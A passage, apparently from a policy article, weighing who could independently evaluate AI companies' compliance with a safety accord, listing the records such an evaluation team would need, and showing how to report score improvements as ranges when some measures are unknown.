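METR knows the companies best, but it might be assessing its own work if one of them names it as the auditor. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has the technical skill, but it belongs to the administration that sponsored the accord. The Future of Life Institute already collects much of the public evidence, but it campaigns on AI risk, so companies could dismiss a harsh verdict from it.

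A better choice would be a university team funded by a source with no investments in AI companies and including at least one member who has worked as a professional auditor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine the task force's side of the programme. LaCasse reports growing interest in the task force among members of Congress, so the new Congress might well request that review.

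The team would need:

- the auditors' contracts, including any limits on what they can examine or publish;
- a list of the records that each auditor asked for and didn't get;
- the board committee's rules, membership and minutes on safety;
- planned and actual launch dates, with the reasons for any delay;
- private interviews with the internal team, the auditors and staff who build the models;
- agendas and minutes from the signatories' regular meetings on standards.

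Microsoft and Amazon would have to provide similar material, although they have promised nothing. The team could offer to keep individual documents confidential and to let the companies correct factual errors. It should never pass one company's launch plans to another, because of the antitrust risk. It also needs the right to publish its scores without anyone's approval.

Some companies will probably refuse. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, may not want to hand over records about internal warnings while the company is defending a lawsuit. The team could still publish a result, as long as it shows how much it doesn't know. Suppose a company's baseline has five measures met, seven not met and four unknown, so its true score is between 5 and 9. A year later it has nine met, four not met and three unknown, for a score between 9 and 12. Its gain is then somewhere between

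$$9 - 9 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 12 - 5 = 7 \text{ points.}$$

A gain of zero would count towards failure and a gain of seven would be a large improvement, but outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the company's records. The team should therefore negotiate access before the auditors start work. The companies could help by writing a right of access for evaluators into the contracts they are due to sign with the auditors this month.
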